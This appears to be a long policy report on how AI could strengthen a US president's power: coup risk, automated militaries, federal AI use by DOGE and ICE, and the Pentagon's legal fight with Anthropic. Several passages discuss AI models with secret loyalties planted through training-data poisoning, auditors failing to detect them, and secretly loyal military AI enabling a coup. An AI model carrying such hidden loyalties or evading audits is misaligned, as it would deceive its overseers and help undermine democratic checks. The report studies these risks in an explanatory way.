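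A leader might also gain exclusive access to the strongest AI. AI advice on strategy and law helps a president's opponents too if their systems are equally good. But if a few officials have a much better system than Congress, the courts and the opposition party, they could outmaneuver all of them without any robots. Forethought notes that an executive order already gives parts of the government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A month's lead is useful but much shorter than the monopoly this argument requires.

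A president needs secrecy less than a company executive does, because a president can openly demand obedient systems. But if a president did want a model with a hidden loyalty, the agencies that usually inspect models might not look for it. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the agencies able to test the most advanced models all belong to the executive branch. They have good reasons to search for loyalty to China or to the developer, but much weaker reasons to search for loyalty to the president they work for.

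### An automated military at home

American service members swear to defend the Constitution. Military law requires them to obey lawful orders but does not excuse them for carrying out plainly unlawful ones. When the Army tried Lieutenant William Calley for the killings at My Lai, he said he had followed orders. Military judges upheld his conviction because anyone of ordinary sense would have known that an order to kill unarmed captives was illegal.

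Soldiers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, but military courts presume that orders are lawful, so anyone who refuses an order risks punishment if a court later disagrees. Soldiers are therefore most likely to refuse orders to commit flagrant crimes, and less likely to refuse an order that government lawyers have approved.

Orders to deploy troops inside the United States usually come with legal approval. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. In September 2025 a federal judge in California, Charles Breyer, ruled that the Trump administration had broken the act by using troops for police work in Los Angeles, and the government appealed. But Congress created a large exception in the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops when a state asks for help against a revolt, or without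 a request when rebellion or obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The Insurrection Act sets no time limit on a deployment, and the Supreme Court held in *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a case about an earlier militia law, that the president alone decides whether an emergency exists.

Presidents have used this power well. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957 so that nine Black students could attend a school the governor had tried to keep them out of. Soldiers have no clear reason to refuse such a mission, but they would have a very clear reason to refuse if a president later ordered them to shoot peaceful protesters or keep Congress from meeting.

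These laws rely on people refusing illegal orders, and automation would weaken that check without changing the laws' wording. Davidson told AXRP that programming military robots simply to follow the commander in chief might be completely legal under current law. As in civilian agencies, courts would have few people left to punish for carrying out an illegal order.

Part of the law on domestic deployment also assumes that soldiers are people. Congress lets the military lend equipment to civilian police, but tells the Pentagon to prevent "direct participation by a member" of the main armed services in searches and arrests. A government lawyer could argue that autonomous robots are equipment, so the military can legally lend a thousand of them to a federal police agency. A court might well reject this argument, since the robots would be doing what the rule forbids soldiers to do. But Congress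 could settle the question now by amending the statute.

The main safeguard for autonomous weapons is also weak. The Pentagon requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. Forethought warns that this rule is only a department directive, which the executive branch could rescind at any time. Even if the rule stays in force, one obedient operator supervising many machines might satisfy it.

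Machines could also make some deployments safer. In May 1970, members of the Ohio National Guard fired at students during an anti-war protest at Kent State University and killed four. A robot has no life to protect and could wait much longer before using force. This is a good reason to use robots for some dangerous work, but they make a deployment safer only if the person in command wants restraint.

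A president can never be certain how human troops will react to an order to shoot, and that uncertainty is a deterrent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was needed to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI could also allow for disobedience. An enemy might learn to trigger such disobedience, and commanders want reliable weapons, so armed forces have strong reasons not to build it in.

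### How likely is it?

Davidson told AXRP that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, with no deadline, but called the number "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would build superintelligent AI and that their leaders would face few effective checks. He was less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as installing a secret loyalty in the AI, or that the plan would work technically, and suggested about 40 percent for each.

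Multiplying the chances of those two steps gives 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), so everything else would need a combined chance of about 62 percent to bring the total to 10 percent. The result depends heavily on the guesses. If the two steps had a 20 percent chance each, the total would fall to 2.5 percent.

These steps also describe a coup by a company leader better than one by a president. Davidson noticed this as he spoke and said the total should perhaps be higher, because a head of state could also lead a coup. His estimate is evidence that a specialist takes the danger seriously, but very weak evidence of how likely a president is to attempt a coup. 80,000 Hours calls the probability of extreme power concentration high enough to be very concerning, but gives no figure in that passage.

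### What could stop it

Competition between AI companies is one of the better protections against secret loyalties. Dave Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) points out that a hidden loyalty in one company's model would probably be absent from its rivals' models, so the government could use the models to check each other's work. He also thinks investigators could test for loyalty to specific people, since only about 25 leaders and officials would be high-priority suspects. But he thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, and then no rival's model would be good enough to check the leader's.

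Competition among AI companies does less to stop a president who openly demands obedience, because the president can switch to a more compliant supplier. Measures to restrain companies can even help a president. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI developers could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

Slow military procurement is a stronger obstacle, at least for now. Davidson concedes that robots will not replace soldiers one for one. A real automated military would have hundreds of AI systems controlling different equipment, and contractors and security officers would review them, partly because they already worry about Chinese sabotage. He thinks a company might find it too hard to gain hidden control of all these systems. The reviews would protect less against a coup by a president, who starts with legal command of the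 whole military. Still, buying and fielding the machines would need money from Congress and take years, unless a war or a scare sped up the process.

A plotter would not need to automate the whole military, because a small force can win if the others do nothing, according to Singh. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of military AI were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

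His example also shows a limit of training AI models to refuse. The tests described earlier found that many models already refuse flagrant requests, and an army of machines that always did so would be harder to corrupt than one of people. But it is much easier to build machines that refuse to join a coup than machines that resist one. Human soldiers can decide to defend the legislature, but few people would want armed robots to decide for themselves which side in a constitutional dispute is legitimate. Supporters of a strong presidency would reasonably object that such machines had escaped civilian control. The Forethought researchers admit they do not know what an AI system should do when different authorities disagree about the law.

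The last obstacle is that a government needs the public's labor and taxes. Strikers can close ports and hospitals, and taxpayers can stop paying. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI could end a country's need for healthy and empowered citizens, because machines would do the work that makes it rich and strong. Those machines would have to do both office work and most physical jobs. The Forethought report cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could fall below $1 with mass production, but adds that building robots that match people at every task will require significant technical progress. Until such robots exist, a president who seized power would still depend on millions of nurses, truck drivers and electricians.

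People seeking power may also hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on them, as 80,000 Hours notes. Davidson agreed when his interviewer made a similar point, but he worries that companies will spread their AI widely whether or not it is safe.

Researchers are still studying both the distant and the nearer dangers. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, looks for ways to stop attackers from giving models secret loyalties by tampering with training data. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* (2026), a forum post, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model already reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. That is a reasonable concern about sabotage, but replacing a government is much harder than disrupting it.

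Forethought's policy article gives more weight to harms short of a coup, such as prosecuting political enemies on a large scale. A president could do much of this without robot soldiers. Each step might have a plausible legal basis, so soldiers would never receive an order they had a duty to refuse.

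## What has the federal government done with AI so far?

Federal agencies use AI mostly for science, medicine and office work, and nothing they have disclosed comes close to a full cognitive proxy or an automated army. But since 2025 officials have also used it to carry out the president's political program. Some of these uses are documented in agencies' own publications or in court records, while others are reported only by anonymous employees.

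### The official inventory

Every year, agencies must report their uses of AI to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Trump created this requirement at the end of his first term, Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and the Biden administration asked for more detail about risky systems. OMB published the latest inventory, covering 2025, in April 2026. It has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

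Reports differ on how fast the total grew because they start from different counts for 2024. Government Executive starts from 1,757 uses and reports growth of 105 percent. The lower figure in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* fits the 2,133 uses that FedScoop reported for 2024 in another article. Even 70 percent probably overstates the real growth, because NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly by listing research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the total grew by about half, from 2,115 to 3,186.

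The Department of Health and Human Services listed the most uses of AI, followed by NASA and the departments of Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice. The Justice Department listed 170 uses for law enforcement and Homeland Security listed 86, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by Brookings, a Washington think tank.

The inventory leaves out the uses of AI that would matter most in a constitutional crisis. It does not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. In September 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported that nearly 200 AI agents were already running autonomously at that one Pentagon agency, which supplies the armed forces. The inventory also omits AI that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) brought into agencies. Trump set up this cost-cutting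 group on his first day back in office, and the businessman Elon Musk led it in practice.

The number of entries is also a poor measure of how much agencies rely on AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets them report ordinary commercial products in bulk because listing each one would be impractical. Yet more than three-quarters of the largest agencies told OMB they had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

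A few small uses of AI bear directly on presidential power. The health department's Administration for Children and Families uses two AI tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programs. In April 2026, Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, suggested that AI could go through executive orders and other policy documents to keep the government's work "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent", FedScoop reported. These tools are a crude early version of the oracle Rozenshtein described, though they apply only written orders that anyone can read.

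### Canceling grants with ChatGPT

The best-documented case of AI serving a president's program is at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship. In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 of its grants. Two DOGE members directed the cuts and later had to testify under oath. Judge Colleen McMahon concluded from their testimony that DOGE had used ChatGPT to decide which grants promoted DEI, without giving it DOGE's definition of the term, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

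On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled for the scholarly associations that had sued. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* quotes her calling the cuts "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". She also found that DOGE had no lawful authority to make them. Her order permanently bars the government from enforcing the cancellations, and the agency has begun restoring the money, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

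AI probably saved DOGE little work here. Two people reading 1,400 grant summaries at five minutes each would finish in about a week and a half. The cuts were illegal because of who made them and why, and would have been illegal even if DOGE had read every summary. But ChatGPT made it easy for two outsiders to judge grants in fields they may have known nothing about, so they had less need of the agency's own experts, who might have objected or at least asked what counted as DEI.

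The case is encouraging in one respect, since a court forced officials to explain how they had used the software and then reversed the cuts. But the case took 13 months, and some projects will have closed before the money came back. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), a statement by one of the plaintiffs, calls the cuts the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history.

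### Did AI read the staff's messages?

In late January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, sent federal workers an email headed "Fork in the Road", which offered them several months' pay if they agreed to resign. According to Wired's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*, which relied on internal materials its reporters had seen, DOGE affiliates at OPM then used Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, to sort the replies. The task was modest, but Meta would have had no chance to object to how DOGE used the model, because anyone can download Llama 2 and run it on their own computers.

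A second email, in February, asked employees for about five bullet points on what they had accomplished that week. Musk wrote on X that he would treat silence as a resignation, although the email made no such threat. Three sources told NBC that a language model would read the answers and decide whether each person's work was "mission-critical". Musk described the email at the time as a check that employees had a pulse and could answer a message.

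The evidence for this second use is weaker. Members of Congress complained about it in Office of Rep. Beyer's *Congressional letter to administration on DOGE use of AI*, but they relied on press reports, so the letter does not confirm those reports. Cost would not have been an obstacle. If two million employees replied, and a model read 300 tokens (including its instructions) and wrote 50 for each reply, the exercise would cost about $430 a week at Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite prices.

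The most serious allegation concerns the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk’s DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say* (2025) cited two anonymous sources who said Trump appointees had told EPA managers that DOGE was using AI to monitor communications, including those on Microsoft Teams, the agency's chat and video software. A third source said the monitors were looking for "anti-Trump or anti-Musk language". Reuters could not confirm that any such system existed. The EPA said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE, but did not directly address whether AI was being used to monitor its staff.

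If the story is true, a political loyalty check took place inside an agency that enforces environmental laws passed by Congress. Even if it is false, the rumor could have had some of the same effect. One manager reportedly told colleagues to be careful what they said, typed and did. Employees who follow that advice are less likely to argue with an improper order or to tell anyone outside the agency about it.

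Outsiders have tried to settle such questions through the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. American Oversight, a watchdog group, requested the EPA's and DOGE's communications about AI. Another group, Democracy Forward, requested records from four agencies in the summer of 2025. It wanted to know, among other things, whether OPM had used AI to reclassify career employees into posts with less protection from dismissal, a change Gorsuch mentioned in *Slaughter*. OPM (2026) and the other agencies admitted in a court filing that January that none of them had decided the requests by the time the group sued, but they denied breaking the law. The delay shows how long a president's staff could use AI this way before the public learned of it, though a request for records doesn't prove that any agency did.

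### Immigration enforcement and visas

The immigration agency ICE has relied on the data company Palantir for more than a decade. Palantir won a contract for the agency's case management system in 2014, under Obama. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay it about $30 million more for a system called ImmigrationOS. The contract describes software to help officers choose whom to deport first, track people who leave the country on their own, and follow each case from identification to removal. The priorities for deportation include people who have overstayed their visas, so the system resembles the enforcement system that Rozenshtein imagined a president ordering.

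With ImmigrationOS, officers still make the arrests. According to Homeland Security's 2025 inventory, one Palantir tool, ELITE, uses AI to extract addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records, and another uses it to summarize and translate tips from the public. A user guide obtained by the news site 404 Media describes ELITE as a map of possible targets, with a score for how likely each person is to live at the address shown.

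ICE's authority to find and deport people in the country illegally comes from Congress, and many voters wanted more deportations. A tool that finds a person's current address could also keep officers from going to an old one where another family now lives. The main danger is that officers may treat a tool's score as a fact. Guariglia (2026) warned in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* that AI already feeds into immigration decisions through data sources that the people affected often don't know about.

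Press reports about visa holders' speech differ from the documented record. Axios reported in March 2025 that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was starting a program called "Catch and Revoke" that would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for signs of support for Hamas. Immigration law lets the secretary of state revoke visas and, in some cases, have people deported because their presence would harm foreign policy.

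University professors challenged the wider policy of deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian advocacy, and the case went to trial in July 2025. A senior ICE official, Peter Hatch, testified that a team of analysts had looked into more than 5,000 people. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists critics of Israel. In September, Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee, ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment.

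Hatch's testimony suggests that the government did not need AI to single people out for their opinions, because a private group had already made a list. AI would matter more if officials wanted to examine every visa holder. Ten analysts who spent an hour on each person would need about three months to review 5,000 people and 50 years to review a million. A language model could read the material on a million people in days.

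### Linking tax, benefit and citizenship records

Federal agencies have long kept their records separate, partly by law. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974 and strengthened the secrecy of tax returns in 1976, after Nixon had tried to use the tax service against his enemies. In March 2025 Trump signed an order to eliminate "information silos". It required agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records and to help agencies share them. The stated purpose was to find waste and fraud, which are easier to detect when one agency can check another's records.

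The following month, the Treasury agreed to confirm immigrants' addresses for ICE. ICE asked the IRS to check 1.28 million people, and the IRS matched roughly 47,000. In May 2025, Judge Dabney Friedrich refused in one lawsuit to block the agreement, because tax law allows some sharing for criminal investigations. But in November, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had probably broken the law in carrying out the agreement, and she suspended the sharing. The statute requires an agency to supply a taxpayer's address before it can get information, and ICE had often failed to give a usable one.

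DOGE also sought access to Social Security records, which cover almost everyone in the country. A lower court blocked this, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed access while the lawsuit continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the court, admitting that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved. The judges had allowed access partly because of the government's assurances, so a mistake in those assurances weakened the court's control over what happened next.

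The Department of Homeland Security expanded SAVE, a system that agencies use to check immigrants' eligibility for benefits. After the department connected it to Social Security data, states could check their whole voter rolls for noncitizens. Texas ran more than 18 million voters through it and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 possible noncitizens, or about one in 6,600. Officials in Travis County, which includes Austin, said about a quarter of the people on their part of the list had already proved their citizenship.

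These projects did not require advanced AI, since software from the 1990s could compare two lists of names and numbers. They matter because AI can analyze only the records it can reach. A language model that could search tax, benefit, voting and immigration records together would be far more useful to a president looking for critics' mistakes than one limited to a single agency's files. A later president of either party would inherit the connections between these records.

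### The rules under Biden and Trump

Biden's October 2023 order on AI, and the OMB memorandum that followed in March 2024, required agencies to assess any AI that affected people's rights or safety. His national security memorandum of October 2024 extended the effort to the military and intelligence agencies. A framework issued with it banned certain uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or letting AI alone decide someone's immigration status. But the memorandum also encouraged the security agencies to adopt more commercial AI, and Guariglia criticized it for adding companies' trade secrets to the government's existing secrecy.

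Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back, but OMB's April 2025 memorandum kept the inventory of AI uses, the chief AI officers in each agency, and extra checks for risky systems. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) cites the memorandum as a reason for publishing the central bank's own list. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and named DEI as the chief example of a bias to avoid. Few people want the government to use a politically biased model, but the order leaves the president's own appointees to judge what is neutral.

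The most important change was to the test for which systems need extra checks. Under Biden, the checks applied when AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while under Trump they apply when its output is "the principal basis" for one. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 tips about possible threats, and an FBI agent reads the top 50 and decides which to investigate. The model has influenced what happens to the 950 tips the agent never read, but an official could say that the agent's judgment was the principal basis for each investigation.

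Brookings compared more than 1,000 AI uses listed in both the 2024 and 2025 federal inventories and found that 32 had lost their high-risk label. Nine were Justice Department law enforcement tools, including AI that sorts threats for FBI field offices. In more than half the cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision at all.

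However, about 85 percent of the matched systems that had the old label also received the new one under the new test. The number of high-risk systems rose from 351 to 445, although their share of the inventory fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent. Compliance is a larger problem. More than 85 percent of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required information on risk management. An agency may have tested its systems without reporting it, but Congress and the public cannot tell whether it did.

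Agencies had until April 2026 to make these systems comply or switch them off. Around the deadline, several added details to their inventories, while some removed the high-impact label. In August, OPM advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter rules, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). This could matter for presidential control because the administration's 2025 hiring plan asked applicants to write about how they would advance the president's executive orders. An agency that used AI to score those answers could screen for political loyalty with very little effort.

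The Small Business Administration's inspector general concluded that the agency needed a board to oversee AI and a better way to identify high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). But an inspector general can only recommend changes. The White House wrote both presidents' safeguards and can rewrite them, as Trump did within hours of taking office. The duty to publish an inventory is more secure because Congress put it in a statute.

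### Is the government too slow to be dangerous?

Sceptics can point out that the government takes years to adopt new software. O'Keefe and colleagues, who are worried about presidential power, conceded in May 2026 that the most advanced AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch. They expect agencies to lag behind private companies for some time.

Brookings gives several reasons. Agencies start preparing a budget a year and a half before the money arrives, by which time the AI they planned to buy may be obsolete. They also lack people who understand AI. Of the more than 56,000 advertisements for technical jobs the government has posted since 2016, just under 3 percent mentioned it. The cuts of 2025 may have made this worse, since recent hires were the easiest to dismiss and many of the AI specialists were new. Among systems whose stage of development agencies reported,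 almost 60 percent were still plans or pilots.

Political pressure has not always overcome these obstacles. A DOGE presentation that The Washington Post obtained in July 2025 proposed using AI to identify about 100,000 federal rules for removal, with a target date of January 2026. The government fell far short of that number. An agency must usually give the public notice, consider comments and explain its reasons before it repeals a rule. Using AI to draft the repeal faster does not remove those steps, and it may even make the repeal easier to challenge. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported concerns that agencies using AI would find their decisions harder to explain and defend.

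There is also little sign that AI has replaced many of the employees who left. The GAO found that nearly 378,000 people left 22 large agencies over 2025, and it attributes the decline in staff to resignation incentives, layoffs and hiring limits. Department of Veterans Affairs officials told Congress in July 2026 that AI would not replace the people who process claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Representative Nikki Budzinski, a Democrat, said some employees had reported that the software produced incorrect information.

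An official at the State Department estimates that its chatbot saves each user about two hours a week. If this is right and all two million federal employees saved as much, the time saved would equal the work of about 100,000 people, less than a third of the fall in federal employment since Trump returned to office. The estimate could soon be out of date, because AI agents can now finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

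By the autumn of 2026, the cuts had begun to affect how agencies supervise AI. Rudolf Rojas, who manages technology and security programs at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff. He wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with as few permissions as possible and constant monitoring of the networks they use. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, still favored human checks (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Rojas was describing a shortage of money and people, and did not suggest a plan to give the president more control. But if other agencies reach the same conclusion, they will lose some of the people who might have noticed an unlawful instruction.

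Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that a president will soon run every office through one model, but it protects much less against small projects like the grant cuts. DOGE used ChatGPT for those cuts without waiting for a new budget, a long procurement or a risk assessment, and it needed only two people to direct the work. The procedures that slow agencies down often also make them test and disclose their systems, so a White House that skips them acts faster and more secretly.

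## How has the executive used its power over AI companies and the states?

The Trump administration has fought both state legislatures and AI companies over limits on AI that the White House did not choose. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold money from states that kept them. Two months later, the Pentagon tried to bar the developer Anthropic from government work because the company would not drop two restrictions on military use of its Claude models.

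### Two limits in a contract

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms they accepted under Biden ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Trump administration kept both limits when it expanded the work in 2025. That July the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not see how the military was using Claude.

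In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, such as the analysis of purchased location records.

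Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, which would let the Pentagon exclude the company as a danger to national security. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic provide Claude without limits, though that would treat the company as essential rather than dangerous.

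Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. He signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on two statutes. According to Gizmodo, the government had never before given an American company this designation.

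Agencies with no role in war complied within days, including the Treasury, the health department and the housing finance regulator. So did the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had traditionally kept some distance from the White House. The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* four months later, so the custom of independence seems to have weakened before the law changed.

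### Why the Pentagon objected

The Pentagon's main argument is that a supplier able to forbid lawful operations holds a share of military power without answering to the public. In a democracy, Congress and the courts decide what is lawful and voters choose the commander in chief, but nobody elected Amodei. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog, emphasizes the practical side of this argument, that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

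Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also complained that the company had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call it for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He objected, too, that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to how it had used Claude. Still, a commander has good reason to avoid a supplier whose permission might be needed in the middle of an operation, even if the supplier would nearly always give it.

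Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, took the argument further. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson replied that if AI resembles a nuclear weapon, no government will let a private company dictate how its armed forces may use it, and a government that felt threatened would have every incentive to destroy the company. He shared the worry about surveillance but thought Congress should change the law to address it. The economist Noah Smith, a critic of Trump, agreed with much of this. He argued that a state has to hold a monopoly on force, and that a company that controlled a decisive weapon would be a rival to the government.

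Thompson and Smith explain well why governments will want control of very powerful AI, but their argument supports legislation much better than it supports punishing one company. Democracies can live with a state monopoly on force because the law limits how officials use it, but the law on surveillance has large gaps. If the government had sole command of the strongest AI, a president would also need far fewer people's cooperation to misuse it, which is what the Forethought researchers worry about.

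### Could the government have just canceled the contract?

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, agrees with the Pentagon that Amodei should not decide when autonomous weapons are ready. In his essay *Clawed*, published a few days after Trump's announcement, he argued that the government should therefore have canceled the contract, explained why, and bought AI from someone else. Instead it threatened to ruin the company. Ball saw this as an attack on private property, because owners who must sell on the government's terms or lose their business do not really control what they own. He also saw it as an attack on free speech. Klein interviewed him in *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* and introduced him as furious at his former colleagues' actions.

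The sums support Ball's distinction between canceling a contract and punishing a company. Canceling would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. It made this estimate for a lawsuit, and its revenue grew in the spring after a judge had blocked the measures. But even a much smaller loss would have been out of proportion to a disagreement over one contract.

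Cancelling Anthropic's contract might not have been enough for the Pentagon, however, because other contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military, and it would have remained in many military systems. This is a good reason to exclude Claude from those systems, but it does not explain why the housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes tank parts could not use it to answer customers' emails.

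The government could also have used the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to cooperate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that this would have been less bad than the designation, because the government would have had to look authoritarian and accept the bad publicity. The prospect of bad publicity is useful if it makes officials hesitate, but compulsion would not have kept Claude out of mass surveillance.

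The Pentagon also had other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that many companies had never raised these concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A company's refusal therefore does little to restrain a president unless its competitors refuse too. Anthropic's refusal did make the question public, which a quiet agreement on "all lawful uses" would not have done.

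### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Companies can challenge the use of the older one, from 2010, in a federal trial court, and Anthropic did so in San Francisco. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| | San Francisco, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
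|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Actions under review | The designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The designation only |
| Free speech | The government retaliated | The government did not retaliate |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

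In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee, found little evidence that Anthropic was dangerous. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that the company could disable Claude during a battle. By the time Lin ruled, the government had stopped defending that claim, because Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left only its argument that it could not trust Anthropic.

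Lin did not think officials had behaved as if they feared sabotage. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and, according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to answer the accusations first, since it could easily have corrected the mistake about disabling Claude.

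The judge ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Guariglia (2026) pointed out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that she also left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech.

The D.C. Circuit had already shown more deference to the military in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the lawsuit. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, and they thought the risk to one company's finances was "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

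In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon. Trump appointed both judges (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). They held that the 2018 law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", Katsas wrote. The court also observed that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

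Katsas also answered the point that had persuaded Lin. He argued that even if Anthropic cannot change a model the military has already installed, the military will need new versions, which Anthropic trains. The Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", he wrote. Lin had noted that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Whether that is enough depends on how well the tests can find hidden behavior, and in some experiments, auditors who could only question a model missed its hidden loyalties. But this uncertainty applies to every supplier's models.

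Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of the Republican George H. W. Bush, dissented. She pointed out that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so took "manipulate" to mean something deceptive and subversive. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She warned that the company's replacement would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

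### How can both rulings stand?

The rulings do not contradict each other on the statutes, because a company can pose a risk under a law that covers "any person" without being "an adversary" under the older one. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. Neither court is above the other, because appeals from San Francisco go to the Ninth Circuit. As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

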